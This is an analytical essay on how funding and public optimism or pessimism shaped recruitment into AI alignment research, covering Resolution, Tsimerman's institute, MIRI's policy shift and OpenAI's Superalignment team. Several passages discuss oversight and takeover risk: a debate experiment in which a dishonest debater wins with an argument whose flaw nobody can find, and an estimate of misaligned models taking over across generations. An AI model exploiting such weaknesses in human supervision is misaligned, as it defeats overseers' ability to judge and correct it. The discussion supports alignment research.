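Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funds both research and efforts to restrict AI. His priorities include data centre certification, speed limits on AI development, liability laws, committees that can veto projects, and off-switches. He also wants to support hardware that would help people control AI, and beneficial uses of the technology. The fund gave about $35 million in 2025.

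Tallinn's priorities don't imply that he has given up on technical alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible would want to restrict AI, and so would someone who thinks researchers will solve it if they have another twenty years. To tell which view is behind his priorities, we would need to know whether he would still fund the push for AI speed limits if he expected a solution by 2028, and whether he would fund alignment research if he thought no speed limit would ever pass.

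### What money can and can't buy

A funder who has decided that alignment is tractable still has to get researchers to work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers used data from the US National Institutes of Health to study how scientists responded when the agency offered money for research on particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount of money to get a scientist to move even slightly away from her usual subject. But more productive scientists tended to pursue these grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

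If alignment is similar, a call for proposals will mostly attract people whose work is already close to it. A specialist in the mathematics of machine learning may need only a small grant to look at an alignment problem, while an economist would need far more. Recipients of the Alignment Project's 60 grants include economists, cognitive scientists and mathematicians, but some may be applying their existing methods to a new example. Medical researchers with established laboratories have more to lose by changing topics than graduate students do, so Myers's result may exaggerate the cost of attracting newcomers to alignment.

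John Wentworth, who thinks most of the field works on the wrong problems, worries that money will attract people too easily. He once said he would rather alignment had no funding than government funding, which he compared to the "war on cancer". He argued that politicians spent heavily on cancer research, and that a smaller share of cancer treatments now pass clinical trials than of treatments for other diseases. He thought it plausible that a tenth of the funding would have produced roughly the same benefits.

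Wentworth fears that useless research will damage the field as well as waste resources. In his view, ordinary researchers, rather than the best ones, determine which ideas spread. If most of them do useless work, they will come to judge success by standards that useless work can meet, and reviewers will award grants by those standards. Newcomers will then learn the wrong methods, and good researchers will have trouble finding each other. He expects the problem to be worse in alignment than in cancer research, because alignment has no test as good as clinical trials for showing which ideas were wrong.

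The comparison with cancer is weaker than it looks, because cancer treatments may fail more often simply because cancer is harder to treat, and a field with plenty of money can afford to test less likely ideas. If a funder backs ten unlikely projects instead of two safe ones, its success rate should fall even if the projects lead to more discoveries. People who replied to Wentworth pointed out that machine learning makes rapid progress despite being a huge field with a lot of public funding. One credited France's success in pure mathematics to its many permanent, publicly funded posts. Another said private funders of AI safety also judge applicants by mostly superficial signs, so a government might not do much worse.

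The person who brought up machine learning suggested that the field may do well partly because experiments show researchers whether a method works. Wentworth replied that the most dangerous parts of alignment are those without good feedback of this kind. This part of his argument also applies to private funding. A funder that triples its spending in a year has to rely on somebody's judgment of hundreds of projects, and the more specialised the work, the fewer people can tell whether it is any good. Open Philanthropy had this difficulty with five results from MIRI.

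Funders may also reward caution without meaning to. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) wishes the typical AI safety researcher would attempt much more ambitious problems, and thinks job and funding incentives discourage it. One researcher replied that he was glad some people had taken such risks, but that attempts to explain fully what happens inside models had probably been bad for the field, because they occupied people who could have done something else and because the ambition itself made the research worse. He wished those researchers had either chosen more practical goals earlier or been much more careful about describing their progress towards the ambitious ones.

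## Mathematicians and alignment theory after AI began proving theorems

Alignment theory is among the most ambitious projects in the field, and for years few people expected it to be useful in time. In 2026 AI systems began solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and some researchers concluded that theoretical work could now progress much faster. Within months, a group of them had a grant of $160 million, and a winner of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, had moved from number theory to AI safety.

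### Why theory had looked too slow

Theorists want to know how a system will behave before anyone builds it. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours why he doesn't trust experiments on weaker systems to settle this. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it produced horribly racist poems. The team could change the training and try again, but people may not get a second try with a system much smarter than they are.

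Theorists look for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if a training method gets enough time and data. Resolution, an organisation Irving has since co-founded, says such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks.

Theorists also look for reasons why a method would fail. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who tested debate with people in place of models. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know the answer. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. If the honest debater said there must be a flaw somewhere, the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw would point to it. Barnes had found and fixed other weaknesses in the rules, but she couldn't fix this one. Irving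 says the problem is easy to describe mathematically, that it could affect any method in which AI helps people supervise AI, and that nobody has a good solution.

The main doubt about this kind of work was whether it would be ready soon enough. Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised the same doubt about MIRI's research in 2016. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an essay by an academic mathematician, recalls that MIRI once tried to divide alignment into problems mathematicians would enjoy, and later mostly gave up on finishing its agenda in time. Resolution acknowledges that no nonprofit working on theory has yet changed how companies train their most advanced models.

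Irving thinks superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will most likely arrive within two or three years. Theorists who wanted support therefore had to persuade people that they could finish their work much sooner than expected.

### The case for automating it

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), mathematicians widely thought the result good enough for the top journals. Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?* describes OpenAI's release on 6 October of 372 AI-produced results on open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

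By May, some people concerned about safety were already arguing that the field should use AI's ability to prove theorems while this gave it an advantage. They expected AI to be nearly superhuman at mathematics by early 2027, and thought it was improving faster at mathematics than at AI research. People's ability to understand and verify models might therefore grow faster, for a time, than the models' own abilities. To benefit, the field would need software that helps turn vague safety questions into precise statements for AI to prove, and organisations that could spend over $100 million on such work, but hardly anyone was building either.

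The forecast about mathematics has held up very well, but it's less clear that AI research is lagging behind. In his newsletter *Import AI* (issue 478), Clark (2026) reports that one researcher at the startup Mirendil trained a decent coding model from scratch in three and a half months. He thinks this would have taken a team of ten or more a year earlier. If AI speeds up its own development as much as it speeds up theory, theorists may have less time to work, even though they will get more done each month.

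Resolution's argument depends more on how easily proofs and experiments can be checked than on which is faster. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, so researchers can let AI attempt thousands of proofs and keep the valid ones. Experiments are harder to judge, because a method that works on today's models may fail on a superintelligent system. Resolution also plans to test its theories by experiment, which gives it two different ways to catch a mistake. It calls a proof "worth a thousand experiments", but admits that its proofs will concern simplified models of training, so even a correct one won't guarantee that a real system is safe.

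Irving adds that some easy discoveries may remain because few people have looked for them. Researchers have spent only a year or two studying models' "personas", the bundles of traits that tend to change together in training. He thinks that if the mathematics is shallow, good theorists could make progress in six months or a year. If progress takes decades of deep theory, he expects things to be "very rough".

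### Where automation could fail

One of Resolution's early results is a computer-checked proof, written by AI agents, of the resolution of singularities, a theorem in geometry that Heisuke Hironaka first proved in 1964. Singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn, relies on this theorem. According to Clark, a researcher worked with AI agents to write a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Other agents then carried it out in about a week, writing some 600,000 lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The estimated cost was $135,000.

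Resolution says it has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory. But Hironaka had supplied the definitions and the proof six decades earlier, and alignment theorists have no such literature to follow. Resolution says choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and acknowledges that AI doesn't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers.

Owen Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty can be used to estimate how much AI would improve theorists' chances of solving alignment. Suppose a theory of alignment will take between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, the field has already spent 1,000 without success, and 100 theorists have three years left. Without AI, they would have about a 6% chance of success. If AI made them ten times as productive, they would have about a 30% chance, even though the problem would be no easier.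 But if half their work consisted of choosing definitions and deciding what to prove, and AI made only the other half ten times as fast, their output would less than double and they would have about a 9% chance.

Irving also thinks alignment is harder to automate than capabilities, because developers can learn from failed attempts to make AI more capable. When such an attempt produces a weak model, they notice that it's useless and fix it, but a misaligned superintelligent model may take over before they can fix anything. He imagines that each kind of failure happens 20% of the time. Failing to improve a model would set developers back one generation. But if each generation independently had a 20% chance of taking over, people would have only about an even chance of remaining in control after three generations.

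Some mathematicians doubt that AI that can prove theorems will help much with alignment theory, because nobody can state many of the field's problems clearly. One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thinks many alignment problems are either too vague or too hard to be tractable. An example is how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. The commenter thinks people need philosophical progress before they can list the properties an answer should have. Another commenter, a working mathematician who occasionally thinks about these problems, agreed.

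Others worry that the theory will work and make AI more dangerous, because a better account of how training shapes a model could help companies build more capable ones. One commenter argued that people have so far used mathematics mainly to make the situation worse, by advancing AI's abilities with little regard for controlling them. Irving was important in the early development of RLHF, Richard Ngo's main example of safety research that had this effect. Resolution intends to publish openly by default after checking for dual use, so the risk will depend heavily on how strict those checks are.

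### Who moved, and who paid

Irving founded the organisation in mid-2026 as Sequent, with colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They soon renamed it Resolution. Daniel Murfet, another founder, had already given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus. The founders aim to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which would be a large addition to a small field. They don't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, so Ruth would have to start elsewhere.

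The founders at first hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving agreed to give $160 million six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution. Of this, $108 million is committed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs, not on whether the theory works. This makes sense for a long shot, because useful theorems may not appear on a funder's timetable, but it means that paying the $52 million wouldn't show that Coefficient Giving had become more hopeful about alignment.

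Resolution then recruited some of the people whose kind of work had seemed slowest. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announces a group of five, including the theorists Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's. He says they joined partly to see whether AI could speed up their research, though he isn't sure how much it will help. He thinks their work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally puts a higher priority on efforts to delay it. He also worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable, but his best guess is that the organisation will avoid such research.

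Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, came to AI safety from outside the field. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was going to OpenAI. Cohen (2026) reports in a *Wall Street Journal* profile, *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, that he took leave from Toronto and wants to use mathematicians' methods of verification to study AI. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he thought the best place to work on AI safety was inside a company that builds AI.

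By September, Tsimerman was also setting up the independent Mathematical AI Safety Institute as its scientific director, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving, according to Hemmadi (2026), *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*. The institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers. The first full semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

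A semester's visit lets a professor find out whether she can make progress on alignment without giving up her post or deciding beforehand that the problem is solvable. We won't know how many visitors will carry on with alignment work until some of them have gone home.

### What moved them

Resolution's founders argued that AI had made faster theoretical work possible, but also that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that alignment was not on track. They knew of no single approach that was highly likely to succeed, and described their projects as bets, "all of which could fail". Irving told 80,000 Hours that his pessimism comes mainly from the lack of time and his optimism from a few signs that good behaviour can carry over to new situations. He could work on alignment, and his funder could support him, without believing that anyone would probably solve it.

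AI's mathematical ability also cannot explain why these people work on theory. The alignment team at the UK institute was already paying for theory through the Alignment Project in 2025, and Murfet had left his university before Resolution existed for him to join. AI seems to have changed the scale of their plans, though other causes contributed besides a belief about tractability. Resolution says it is being more ambitious partly because much more money is available, and Coefficient Giving was expanding its spending in many areas at the time. Irving's own reason for leaving the UK institute was that it would be better for his partner to be back in the United States.

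Tsimerman's alarm also came first. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper classifying the ways in which AI could kill all or almost all of humanity. He told Quanta Magazine, "The risks are super high, the stakes are super high", and said that people therefore need a very high level of assurance. He thinks mathematicians can help, though he told Be Giant, "We don't have the right ideas yet". He added that mathematicians are comfortable when they don't know the answers. *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology. These statements express confidence that his profession has the right skills, which he could have even if he thought the odds of solving alignment were poor.

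His old career had also become less attractive. He expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years, and has stopped taking graduate students because the careers they are preparing for may not exist. The podcast TOE describes him as grieving even as he leaves academia. He loved being the first to solve hard problems in mathematics, but he told Be Giant that his institute would be "thrilled to be scooped" on safe superintelligence, which suggests that he isn't just looking for a new competition to win.

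The Fields Medal alone could explain the timing of Tsimerman's move. He has reconsidered his career after each big success. As a teenager, he gave up competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, since he could only spoil his record. For two years before winning the Fields Medal, he chose projects to improve his chances. He learned in January 2026 that he had won, four months before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Someone who had worried about AI for years but wanted to win the medal first might have moved in the summer of 2026 even if AI had never proved a theorem.

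Among other mathematicians, fear about work seems more common than hope or fear about alignment. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that the author's colleagues are mostly afraid of losing their jobs, and that some leading mathematicians are going to OpenAI without having thought about extinction for five minutes. The year before, colleagues who heard the case that AI might kill everyone responded with disbelief. Now some also ask what they should do. The author mainly hopes to talk mathematicians out of helping to build more powerful AI, and considers recruiting them to alignment "much more of a stretch goal".

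This fear makes mathematicians open to other work, but it doesn't determine what they choose. Some might move into alignment because an institute offers a semester's funding, an essay persuades them their skills would help, or the salary is good, as it also is at Resolution. Irving says it has become easier to interest top researchers from other fields because everyone is more worried, so that worry may also be drawing in some mathematicians.

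Not every new theory group relies on AI's ability to prove theorems. The founders of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, come from cryptography and other fields. They have turned vague ideas into precise definitions and working mechanisms before, and they hope to do the same for AI safety. This reasoning could persuade cryptographers even if AI were bad at mathematics, because it rests on their own field's history.

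For most people, though, the possible causes are hard to separate because they all stem from AI becoming much better at mathematics. Within a few months, this made alignment theory look quicker to do, superintelligence look closer and a career in pure mathematics look worse. We can't judge from one person's account how much each of these mattered, and Tsimerman is especially unusual.

Comparing mathematicians in different specialities might help show why they move. If they move because they fear for their careers, those whose specialities AI has disrupted most should leave first, and many should choose jobs unrelated to safety. If they move because alignment theory looks feasible, many complexity theorists should join, since they study what limited computing power can achieve and Resolution wants to use their methods. But OpenAI's October results included theoretical computer science, so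 complexity theorists may have become more hopeful about alignment and less sure of their jobs in the same week.

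## What followed pessimistic public statements

Resolution's founders think there is very little time left, but they also think theorists could use it well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, offered no such encouragement on 1 April 2022, in a post titled as an announcement of MIRI's new "Death with Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore aim to help it die with slightly more dignity.

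Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on April Fools' Day 2022, and some readers wondered whether he was serious. A colleague at MIRI later explained that only the title and a closing exchange about the date were jokes. Pessimism at MIRI predated the post. In 2014 Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's executive director, reportedly put the chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI at 5%. But MIRI's staff didn't all agree. When Rob Bensinger asked in 2021 about the risk from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, three of the five MIRI staff who answered put it at 66–70% and the other two at 96% and 98%.

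Yudkowsky set out his reasons two months later in *AGI Ruin*. His bar for success was low, and he said he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought a solution existed, and guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he doubted that they would find the solution in time, or that more effort would help. He expected a billion dollars to produce "mostly noise", because neither the field nor its funders could recognise real progress. He said paying geniuses from other fields $5 million each wouldn't work either, though he had slightly more hope in large rewards for good work already done. He also said that reading his list couldn't make someone a core alignment researcher.

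Under Kim Witte's model of fear appeals, this message is close to the worst possible one for recruitment, because it describes an overwhelming threat, denies that the obvious remedy works, and tells most readers that they couldn't carry it out anyway.

### Why Yudkowsky counted log-odds

Yudkowsky knew that telling people humanity would almost certainly not survive could paralyse them. If the chance of survival is close to nothing, doubling it only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people aim for dignity instead, which he defined as the log-odds of humanity's survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity, however small the odds were. If the chance starts at one in a million, twenty such projects would together raise it to about 50%.

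| Project | Chance before | Chance after | Bits earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 1 |
| 10th | 0.05% | 0.10% | 1 |
| 20th | 34% | 51% | 1 |

The twentieth project adds about 17 percentage points and the tenth adds only about 0.05, but the twentieth would add almost nothing without the nineteen before it.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short online explanation, compares changing the goal with other ways to keep going when nothing seems likely to work. People could change their psychology, which is hard, or persuade themselves that some plan will succeed. But a false belief would affect their other conclusions and lead to bad decisions. Yudkowsky therefore prefers that people change their goal rather than their beliefs.

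Yudkowsky was especially worried about people who assume a plan will work because everyone is doomed otherwise. Someone who makes three such assumptions, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has less than a 1% chance of existing. He thought people who reason like this rarely keep track of how many assumptions they have made.

If we start from one overall estimate of the chance of survival, the new measure, log-odds, always ranks projects in the same order as probabilities do. It changes only how large the gains feel. But it can mislead people who are unsure how bad things are. Suppose Ruth thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 50% or one in a million. One project would double the odds, but only in the bleak case. Another would raise 50% to 58%, but only in the hopeful case. If she averages the gains in bits, where one bit is a doubling of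 the odds, she will choose the first project, which earns half a bit against about a quarter for the second. If she averages the gains in probability, she will choose the second, which adds four percentage points, while the first adds less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because effort matters most at those odds. He now thought the chance was close to zero, so he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. His effort followed the logistic model rather than log-odds, and he is the best-documented case of pessimism reducing someone's effort in 2022.

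### How readers responded

Some readers reported despair. One said the April post had brought them to tears, and asked MIRI for guidance on mental health. The same reader guessed, without data, that 10–40% of AI researchers who deal with the subject daily are badly hurt by it. Another reader thought the post was true and important, but was leaving the problem alone because they had no ideas for solving it that would satisfy Yudkowsky.

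Others accepted the odds but wanted a different attitude. Within about a week, Jeffrey Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* borrowed a principle from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and play as if they will draw one. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but found it much more motivating, because "dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting.

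Ladish also reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him their motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing. This is the most direct evidence that the pessimism demoralised a capable researcher, but it is a second-hand account of one unnamed person, and Ladish said he didn't know how large the effect was.

At least two readers had the opposite reaction. One wrote that the April post, together with a report on an alignment strategy that didn't seem to work, had made them realise that nobody knew what to do, and had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". This reader said that some people are motivated by knowing that the world is doomed by default and that the experts can't be expected to save it. The other reader described much the same experience and said they had decided to reorganise their life around it.

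The distinction between the five beliefs about solvability helps to explain this response, which Witte's model doesn't predict. Someone may stay out of alignment because they assume that experts are already solving the problem. If Yudkowsky persuades them that the problem is very hard, he also persuades them that the experts aren't about to solve it. The second conclusion may matter more to their own plans, especially if they don't accept his claim that newcomers can't help.

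A few people looked for things to do other than research. One asked what they could do besides independent alignment work, and another suggested helping to build the AI safety movement in their area. When MIRI later announced its move into policy, one commenter promised to make talking to ordinary people and policymakers a top priority.

Yudkowsky's pessimism also put off some people who never believed it. One commenter's brother decided not to worry about AI because he regarded Yudkowsky as an alarmist and thought the people around him seemed like a cult. A survey that recorded only whether people worked on alignment would not distinguish him from those who stayed out of the field because they despaired.

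### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in their own research before Yudkowsky's posts. In 2017 they began a new programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that since 2023 its main aim had been an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and that policy and communications would probably come ahead of research. His reasons were that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that it could influence the public.

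Yudkowsky had argued in *AGI Ruin* that people couldn't simply decide not to build AGI, because if the leading developers held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. But in March 2023 he called for a global moratorium on large training runs in *TIME* magazine. He said in an interview the next day that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, until friends kept telling him that people outside the tech industry were open to it. The article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their p(doom).

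MIRI's leaders turned to policy without becoming optimistic about it. Bourgon thought it "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse. Extreme pessimism about alignment hadn't been enough to make them leave alignment research, and Soares had stayed for years after giving his 5% estimate. They shifted after he and Yudkowsky ran out of promising research directions and policy began to look slightly better.

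One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength in the longer term and that it could have more effect on AI companies than on governments. A commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but succeed in "dissuading people from doing technical research". MIRI kept some research going, however, and often directed researchers and engineers who didn't fit its own unusual projects to Redwood Research.

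The new strategy also created work for people who could not have joined the old research programme. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, Mitch describes joining MIRI's communications team in 2024 after teaching high-school English for nineteen years. Mitch blames apathy for much of the danger, and counts as apathy both the belief that nothing can be done and the belief that responsible adults will take care of it. Mitch "almost looked away" when MIRI advertised the job.

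The 2022 posts can't have caused Mitch's concern about AI, because Mitch had volunteered for MIRI's predecessor before starting to teach. Mitch's remark, "I was an English teacher. What could I do?", expresses doubt about being able to help. A job opening for a writer addresses that doubt better than any argument about whether alignment can be solved.

### What the 2025 book brought in

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. But they add that "the situation is not hopeless", because people can still prevent anyone from building one. MIRI (2025) quoted this passage in a fundraising appeal that December. Yudkowsky and Soares are no more hopeful about alignment than Yudkowsky was in 2022, but this time they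 offer a remedy that readers without technical training can support.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI then held its first fundraiser since 2019, with a target of $6 million. The table combines the money MIRI raised by the end of December with two large gifts that followed. The figures come from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

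| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| About 155 returning donors | $1.1 million |
| About 195 new donors | $0.7 million |
| Matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million |
| Anonymous donor, January 2026 | $2.9 million |
| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10 million |

The December total of $3.4 million missed the target but was still the most MIRI had raised in a fundraiser. Together with later gifts, it roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. We can't say how much of this the book caused. MIRI hadn't asked the public for money in six years, so some of the new donors may have been waiting for an appeal since long before the book came out. More than two thirds of the $1.8 million that donors gave arrived in the last week of December, as the deadline for matched donations approached. However, MIRI thinks a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have reduced donations from supporters who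 had given generously in earlier booms.

Two donors supplied nearly four fifths of the roughly $16 million in the table. Moskovitz is also one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, so he was paying for a campaign to stop superintelligence while paying far more for research that might make it safe. His gift is evidence that MIRI's message didn't put off a major alignment funder, but it doesn't show that he moved money away from alignment research.

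MIRI's hiring is less informative. In December 2025 it had about seven people working on communications, including Yudkowsky and Soares, and didn't yet know whether it could afford one or two more people or many more. A 2024 MIRI newsletter had already described the team as growing again, so the growth began before the book. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, compared with $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest and still concentrated on research, and $5.4 million in 2022, after it had scaled back. By this measure it had recovered most of its former size while doing different work. For 2026 it planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, a category that now includes most of its governance work.

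Most of the people the book moved to act wouldn't appear on MIRI's payroll. MIRI had decided in 2024 to leave protests and grass-roots campaigns to groups such as PauseAI, so readers who wanted to campaign would probably have joined one of those. Others may have decided to work on alignment, which was closer to MIRI's old work. One reviewer put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at only 2.6%, but agreed that the situation was dire and urged people to try to get jobs in alignment.

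### Whether to soften the message

Ladish argued for a gentler message because he thought Yudkowsky's criticism of other people's plans didn't encourage anyone to come up with better ones. He considered Yudkowsky great at finding flaws and wanted him to keep doing it, but saw the shortage of people trying to make good plans as a bigger problem than the danger of reckless ones.

Yudkowsky's reply, in effect, was that comforting people would do more harm than good. If well-meaning people exaggerate how much hope there is, he argued, nobody can rely on what they say, and they will find it harder to work together if a real opportunity appears. He also argued that false hope draws people and money into plans that can't work. He wrote that he had tried for some time to avoid panicking people, and that it hadn't helped. His colleague at MIRI added that someone who reports a high p(doom) shouldn't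 be held to a stricter standard than someone who reports a low one.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Ladish kept Yudkowsky's probability estimate and changed the words around it. The remaining disagreement is about what those words lead people to do. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, several readers objected that a card player knows which cards are in the deck, whereas nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. People told to play to their outs might seize on the first one they thought of, and a hundred people doing so separately might get in each other's way. Another reader found both framings useful at different times. That reader had needed a period of mourning in 2017, but thought mourning was the wrong mood for getting through a day's work.

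A climate activist who joined the discussion said that so many members of their movement had become too depressed to act that the activist's group had set up training and whole teams to prevent burnout, and that this was working. The group had found that people didn't need optimism to keep going. If that is also true of alignment researchers, organisations could protect morale without anyone changing their public estimates.

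Other critics thought MIRI's claims were too confident and wanted it to soften them. A commenter on Mitch's account argued that experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, that MIRI would be more credible if it said so, and that a 50% chance of everyone dying should be alarming enough. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI speaks only for itself, and that its warning doesn't require alignment to be especially hard, because even easy alignment takes work and everyone might die if companies built superintelligence before doing it. Readers could easily miss this, and a student who thinks "everyone dies" means that alignment is impossible has a reason to stay out of the field that the employee wouldn't endorse.

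*Success without dignity* disputes the estimate itself, arguing that "We aren’t stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and that luck might be enough. If so, people don't need log-odds to make their work feel worthwhile, because each improvement noticeably raises the chance of survival. One participant in these debates gave the hypothetical example of a success in alignment research that cuts an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. Both changes are worth about one bit of log-odds, so the two could agree on how good the research was and still feel very differently about it.

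If Yudkowsky is right that a researcher's plan is hopeless, the researcher loses nothing useful by being discouraged and may find a better plan, but if he is wrong, the field loses work that might have succeeded. Frank critics therefore do the most good when they explain which step of a plan will fail, because the researcher can then check. Saying that every plan will fail discourages people with good plans as much as people with bad ones.

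### Redirected or driven away

The best evidence that pessimism redirects people is MIRI's change of strategy. Its leaders explained their reasons at the time, and its budget shows that they acted on them. But they had formed their pessimistic beliefs themselves, largely because their own research had failed, so their example provides very little evidence about how hearing someone else's pessimism affects what people work on.

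The evidence on the effect of the public statements is only anecdotal. Two readers said they had been moved to act, one promised to take up advocacy, at least two reported distress, and one did nothing. According to Ladish, a researcher's motivation also suffered. These accounts don't show how common each reaction was, because readers who gave up had little reason to comment. None of the commenters reported a year later on what they had done. The field kept growing after 2022, which rules out a mass departure, but a few dozen people may have left, and many more may never have applied.

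On this evidence, pessimism probably redirected more of the people closest to MIRI than it drove away. They had colleagues, salaries and another plan to turn to. There is no good reason to assume the same of a student reading *AGI Ruin* alone, who could more easily stop thinking about the subject without anyone knowing.

People can also agree about who changed what they work on but disagree about whether the change was a loss. If a researcher gives up interpretability to campaign for a halt, the commenter who criticised MIRI's new strategy would say that the field had lost someone to pessimism who might have helped solve the problem. Bourgon would say that the researcher had left a plan with almost no chance of success for one with a slightly better chance.

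## What followed optimistic public statements

In July 2023, fifteen months after Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment, OpenAI announced a plan to solve it in four years. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It said it had no solution and might fail, but was "optimistic that a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem".

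### The promise of a solution

The team's plan, which Leike still favours, was to build an automated alignment researcher that people can trust, then run huge numbers of copies to work out how to align something smarter. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview, Leike called the problem "very tractable" and said he had become much more optimistic over the previous two years. He and his colleagues chose a four-year goal because it felt achievable and because a solution would still be useful if AI progressed very fast.

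As a recruitment message, the announcement was nearly the opposite of *AGI Ruin*. It warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, but told successful machine-learning researchers that alignment was tractable and that "this is your time to make the switch!" It added that they could make enormous contributions even if they had never worked on alignment. Kim Witte's model predicts that such a message will work well, because it combines a serious threat with reassurance that the remedy can work and that the reader is able to help.

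The team didn't grow much, though. It had about 20 people in July 2023, and Leike thought it might have 30 by the end of the year. About 25 remained when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). These figures leave out anyone who joined and left in between, and some of the original members had moved from OpenAI's previous alignment team.

Leike never planned to hire many people. He thought the team was unlikely to exceed 100 in four years, because he expected AI to do the work of millions more. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's success had led more than a hundred people elsewhere in the company to work on making existing models behave well, so it seems to have created more alignment jobs at OpenAI than the promise of a solution did.

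OpenAI also tried to attract outsiders. That winter, its *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The programme offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 to graduate students. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, which OpenAI described on the application page as "a solvable machine learning problem".

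$10 million would pay for at most 100 awards at the advertised sizes. OpenAI wrote both pages before applications closed on 18 February 2024, so neither gives the number of applicants or awards. It awarded at least some of the money, since *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges a Superalignment grant to one of its authors.

The money alone could have attracted applicants, so even a very large number of applications wouldn't show that the promise of a solution had attracted anyone. UK AISI's Alignment Project drew at least 800 applications without setting a date for solving alignment. OpenAI would have had to leave the word "solvable" out of half its invitations to measure the word's effect on applications.

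### What remained after the team

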